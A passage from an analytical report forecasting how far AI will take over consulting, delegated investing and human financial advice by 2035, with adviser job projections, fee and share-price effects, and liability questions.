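| Canadian passive funds, 2016–2025 | 11.4% to 22.6% | 0.09 | 35 |
| Affluent investors using AI investing tools, 2024–2025 | 30% to 37% | 0.32 | 10 |
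| US adults asking AI about health at least monthly, 2024–2026 | 17% to 29% | 0.35 | 9 |

Canada is more than a decade behind the United States in the share of fund money held in index funds, but the odds of a dollar being in an index fund grew almost as fast there. The way Canadians buy funds may have delayed the shift more than it slowed it. Obstacles to AI advisers could have the same effect, with little adoption for years and then growth at the usual pace.

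The last two rows of the table measure how many people ask AI questions or use AI tools. Applying their growth rates to delegation assumes that people will let AI manage their savings as readily as they ask it questions.

The forecast depends as much on the starting share as on the growth rate. About 0.5% of Robinhood customers have an account for AI agents. If the same share of all investors delegate now, and delegation grows at the index funds' recent rate, half of investors would delegate after 52 years. Forecasts based on early growth can also be misleading. Robinhood's agent accounts roughly doubled between early July and late September 2026, and on a logistic curve through those two points, half of Robinhood's customers would use agents in less than two years. But the number of new accounts per week had already fallen.

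The curve also assumes that everyone will eventually adopt. Only 20% of the British public said they would definitely or probably use a financial AI that acts alone, and the true limit may be about that low. Suppose 1% delegate now and *k* is 0.33. After five years, the share would be 5.0% if everyone is a potential user and 4.3% if only 20% are, a difference that a survey could easily miss. After twenty years, the shares would be 88% and 19.5%. So forecasters can infer almost nothing about where growth will stop from its first years, which are all that anyone can observe now.

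Assets may also move to AI advice more slowly than investors do, because young adults use it most and have the smallest savings. AI could advise half of all investors long before it advises on half of all invested assets.

### Asking AI, delegating to it and paying a person

**Consulting.** By Gallup's figures, 13% or 14% of American adults asked an AI tool for financial guidance in the year to spring 2026. If the log-odds rise by about 0.33 a year, half of adults will do so by late 2031. If only the three-quarters of adults who look for guidance in a given year are potential users, reaching half of all adults will take about a year longer. Half of adults will probably be consulting AI about money by the early 2030s, and search engines that answer with AI summaries could make that happen sooner.

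The advice should also improve as chatbots learn more about each user, because people often leave out figures when they describe their finances. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions to ChatGPT, which can see their balances, transactions and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts.

**Delegating.** The forecast range is much wider for people who let an AI agent make and carry out investment decisions. This excludes robo-advisers and target-date funds, which follow fixed rules.

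| Share delegating in 2026 | Share in 2035 at the index funds' rate (0.10) | Share in 2035 at the rate for AI use (0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 9% |
| 4% | 9% | 45% |

A reasonable central forecast is that about a tenth of American investors will delegate their investing to AI by 2035. Reaching 45% would require both a generous starting share and the faster rate. AI companies are trying to speed up delegation. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to help users act on its answers, for example by submitting a credit card application. It bought the personal finance company Hiro Finance a month before it launched account linking, according to The Next Web. Employers could also speed it up by making an AI-managed portfolio the default in retirement plans, as they did with target-date funds.

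**Paying for human advice.** About 24% of American adults used a financial adviser in the past year, according to Gallup. Between 87% and 91% of the clients in Vanguard's hybrid service were still clients after three years. If all advisers kept clients at that rate and attracted no new ones, they would still have 62% to 72% of today's clients after ten years, or 15% to 17% of adults. If better AI doubled the rate at which clients quit, the share of adults would be 9% to 12%.

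About a fifth of adults will probably still use a human adviser in 2035, because some people will still hire one, especially when they retire or inherit money. If that share falls, the main reason will likely be that young people never hire an adviser. Most people with a human adviser will probably consult AI as well, so the three forecasts need not add up to 100%.

### Adviser jobs

Earlier predictions that machines would replace financial advisers have done badly. In 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 58% chance that computers would take over the occupation. But between 2019 and 2024, employment of advisers grew by 28.7% and their wages by 34.3%, according to a Chicago Fed presentation.

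Official projections were too low. In 2019 the US government expected the number of advisers to rise from 271,700 in 2018 to 290,800 in 2028, according to Financial Advisor's *Next decade should have good job opportunities for advisors*. The official count had reached 326,000 by 2024, with robo-advisers on sale throughout those years.

The government has now become much more cautious.

| Projection | Advisers at start | Advisers at end | Growth | Openings per year |
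|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2028 | 271,700 | 290,800 | 7% | – |
| 2024–2034 | 326,000 | 357,200 | 10% | 24,100 |
| 2025–2035 | 299,400 | 303,500 | 1% | 17,100 |

The second row comes from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* and the third from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors*, updated in August 2026. In one year, the occupation's projected growth fell from much faster than average to slower than average. The Bureau says that AI tools "may moderate demand" but expects many people to keep using human advisers for complex advice.

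The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) named business and financial jobs among those potentially susceptible to AI, but the Bureau still projected 10% growth later that year. The Bureau also says in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, such as when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. That makes the cut to 1% more striking, although the Bureau does not say how much of it is due to AI.

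It is less clear whether jobs have already started to disappear. The official count fell by 26,600 between 2024 and 2025, but the number of full-time employed advisers in a separate household survey, reported in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), rose from 400,000 to 444,000. The survey excludes the self-employed, yet its count is still larger, so the two sources evidently define the job differently. The survey figure also fluctuates, rising from 389,000 in 2021 to 432,000 in 2022 and falling back to 400,000 by 2024. Neither series is good evidence of displacement yet.

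The number of advisers could fall without layoffs, because most of the 17,100 yearly openings exist because advisers retire or change occupation. If firms left a third of openings unfilled, there would be roughly 246,000 advisers in 2035, about 18% fewer than in 2025.

The number of jobs also depends on how many clients each adviser can serve. If AI lets an adviser serve 30% more clients, client numbers have to rise by 30% to keep the number of jobs the same. Cheaper advice might attract that many new clients. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reports a claim by the software company Saturn that its AI system can cut the cost of regulated advice in Britain to £800 and make smaller clients worth serving. A firm that charges 1% a year needs a client with £80,000 to collect £800 a year.

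### Fees and share prices

Fees could fall well before clients leave. Advisers at the large American firms still charge about 1% of a client's assets a year, according to *Fear of Meta's Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms* (Kelly, 2026). If firms lost a tenth of their clients' assets and had to cut the fee on the rest to 0.8%, their revenue would fall by 28%, mostly because of the fee cut.

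At a British conference in September 2026, advisers heard that clients had begun to arrive with AI-generated financial plans and to use AI to check their advisers' recommendations, which gives clients a new way to bargain. Professional Adviser's *Advisers see clients arrive with AI-generated plans* (2026) suggests that this could end the 1% fee. That is still a prediction, and there is little evidence so far of a general fall in advice fees.

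Shares of firms that depend on those fees have fallen twice. The first drop came after the start-up Altruist released a tax-planning tool for its AI assistant, Hazel, on February 10, 2026. The second came on September 22, as consumers quickly took up Muse, an AI application from Meta.

| | February 10 | September 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond James | −8.8% | – |
| LPL Financial | −8.3% | more than −6% |
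| Charles Schwab | −7.4% | more than −6% |
| Ameriprise | −6.2% | – |
| Wider market | −0.3% (S&P 500) | −2% (S&P 500 financial companies) |

The February figures match in two news reports, ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth manager stocks sink as Altruist releases AI tax tool* (2026) and Tiger Brokers' *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. Raymond James had its worst day since March 2020.

Share prices reflect profit forecasts on which investors have staked money. If investors believed that displacement by automated advice would halve a firm's value, an 8% fall would mean that they had raised their estimate of the probability of displacement by about 16 percentage points. That is a big change for one product launch and may have been an overreaction. Shares in insurance brokers and private equity firms that had fallen on similar fears that month were already recovering.

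Altruist's tool was also an odd reason to expect the end of human advisers, because Altruist sells it to them. The newsletter *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026) argues that the tool instead threatened Altruist's rivals. Altruist competes with Schwab, LPL and Raymond James as a custodian, holding the assets of advisers' clients.

September's fall may have had more to do with cash than with advice. Brokerages earn money on cash that clients leave uninvested. Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens quoted by Kelly, expects AI agents to move clients' money more efficiently and leave less of it idle. An agent that did only that would cut brokerages' profits without replacing any adviser.

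### What people in the industry expect

Forecasts that AI will take clients from advisers mostly concern the "mass affluent", people who are well off but not rich enough for a private bank. *AI's uncomfortable question for advisors* (Randall, 2026) reports a McKinsey executive's argument that AI could give this group sophisticated guidance. According to The Business Times' *The 'mass affluent' are losing their allure for wealth managers navigating AI* (2026), some wealth managers are already less interested in such clients, who can get "something close to private-banking quality" from AI.

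Milind Mehere, the head of the wealth technology firm Advisor360, told Rogers (2026, *AI a 'reckoning' for wealth management*) that AI is a bigger "reckoning" for the industry than robo-advice was. He argues that people can now upload their own tax and financial statements, so advisers have to offer something smarter. Advisor360 sells technology to advisers, so it profits if they worry about falling behind.

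Wilma Burdis, an analyst at Raymond James, called February's sell-off "completely overblown" and said that "people just want to trust their money with somebody, a person". Raymond James's shares had fallen the furthest in the sell-off. ThinkAdvisor's *Altruist's Big Reveal Sent Wealth Management Stocks Tumbling* (2026) reports a consensus among experts that AI will change advisers' daily work but will not displace fiduciary advisers, who must by law put their clients' interests first.

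The argument that demand will rise rests mainly on age and price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that retiring baby boomers need plans for spending their savings and that their heirs will need advice on what they inherit. Cheaper advice would bring in people whom advisers now turn away. Vanguard's survey of its investors also suggests that demand will rise, though the company sells human advice.

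Mass affluent clients are probably the most likely to replace a human adviser with AI. Someone with $300,000 pays about $3,000 a year at 1%, which is enough to notice, and often has finances simple enough for a chatbot to handle. A family with a business, a trust and homes in two countries gets more for its fee. Most people with very small savings don't have an adviser.

Forecasts for fund managers differ from those for advisers. Rekenthaler expected AI to leave active managers in about the same position, because competitors would copy any advantage and prices would soon reflect it. That is consistent with the poor results of AI trading so far and with Sharpe's arithmetic. The CFA Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Will Clarify What Asset Managers Are Paid For* (2026), a blog post by a former fund executive, predicts that AI will split the job between outside suppliers, who will process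 the information, and the manager, who will decide what suits the client and be accountable for the result.

Index funds are a more immediate danger to active managers. If the ratio of index to active assets keeps growing at the rate it has since 2010, index funds will hold about 75% of long-term fund assets by 2035, compared with 52% in 2025. Chatbots that recommend index funds could push that share higher.

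A few forecasters expected investors' attitudes to be the main obstacle to uptake. An older opinion article in Institutional Investor predicted that AI would transform asset management but that algorithm aversion would hold it back. The author thought that giving people some control over a model would win them over but weaken its results. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments mostly found no such loss, and later studies found less aversion than the early ones, so aversion is a weaker reason to expect slow uptake than it once seemed.

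### Who is liable for AI advice

When advice goes wrong, a client needs somebody to hold responsible. Who that is depends on how the AI reached the client.

| How the client gets AI advice | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot | Usually nobody but the user. In Britain there is no formal route to redress. |
| The user's own AI agent in a brokerage account | The customer, under Robinhood's terms, though nobody has settled the law |
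| A robo-adviser | The registered firm that runs it |
| A human adviser who uses AI | The adviser and the firm |

OpenAI says ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice", which helps keep it in the first row. Rekenthaler saw responsibility as a major obstacle to AI advice as early as 2023. When conventional software fails, the fault lies with whoever gave the instructions, but nobody can trace an AI's steps in the same way.

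Financial firms have been slow to let AI decide alone. A CFA Institute article cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which three-quarters of British financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates agents that trade for retail customers. The article argues that AI cannot take on a fiduciary's responsibility or explain a disappointing result to a client. The claim about explanation is doubtful, since chatbots explain things well, but they cannot take responsibility by paying compensation.

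An AI company could accept liability and charge for it, but this would be expensive for small accounts. Suppose one customer in 200 complains each year and each complaint costs $5,000 to handle. That is $25 per customer, while a 0.25% fee brings in only $14 on a $5,600 account. The same fee on a $500,000 account brings in $1,250, which easily covers the $25. Unless regulators intervene, wealthier clients will probably get AI advice from companies that accept liability for it, and people with small savings will use chatbots at their own risk.

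Stricter rules could speed up uptake, since many people say they want clear protection. They could also slow it down if companies facing large claims made their chatbots refuse to answer.

### Adviser firms as a route for AI

Liability gives firms a reason to have human advisers use AI rather than offer it directly to clients, so clients never have to choose between the two. A firm that adopts an AI system can use it for all its clients at once, much as hospitals did with predictive software for patients. When surveyed, these clients would say they use a human adviser, even if software wrote most of their plan.

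Large companies are investing in this route. In August 2026 Vanguard agreed to buy Altruist for $4 billion. Almazora (2026), in *Vanguard to acquire Altruist, expanding advisor technology reach*, reports that Vanguard's chief executive, Salim Ramji, gave as one reason that many investors in Vanguard's funds choose to work with advisers. The sale closed on December 1, and Altruist will keep its brand and its focus on advisers, according to EconoTimes' *Vanguard Completes Altruist Acquisition, Keeps Altruist Business Standalone* (2026). In September, Anthropic released tools that connect its Claude models to platforms run by Schwab and Vanguard, according to Kelly.

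If AI spreads this way, clients may see little change for years, and the first people to lose work will be junior staff. New advisers used to learn the job by doing research, drafting documents and preparing for meetings. According to *Wealth management has got junior advisors' first 90 days covered* (Williams, 2026), AI tools are taking over that work, and firms do not yet know how else to train people. Becoming an adviser usually takes more than a year of on-the-job training, so firms that stop hiring beginners now will have fewer experienced advisers in the 2030s, even if clients still want them.
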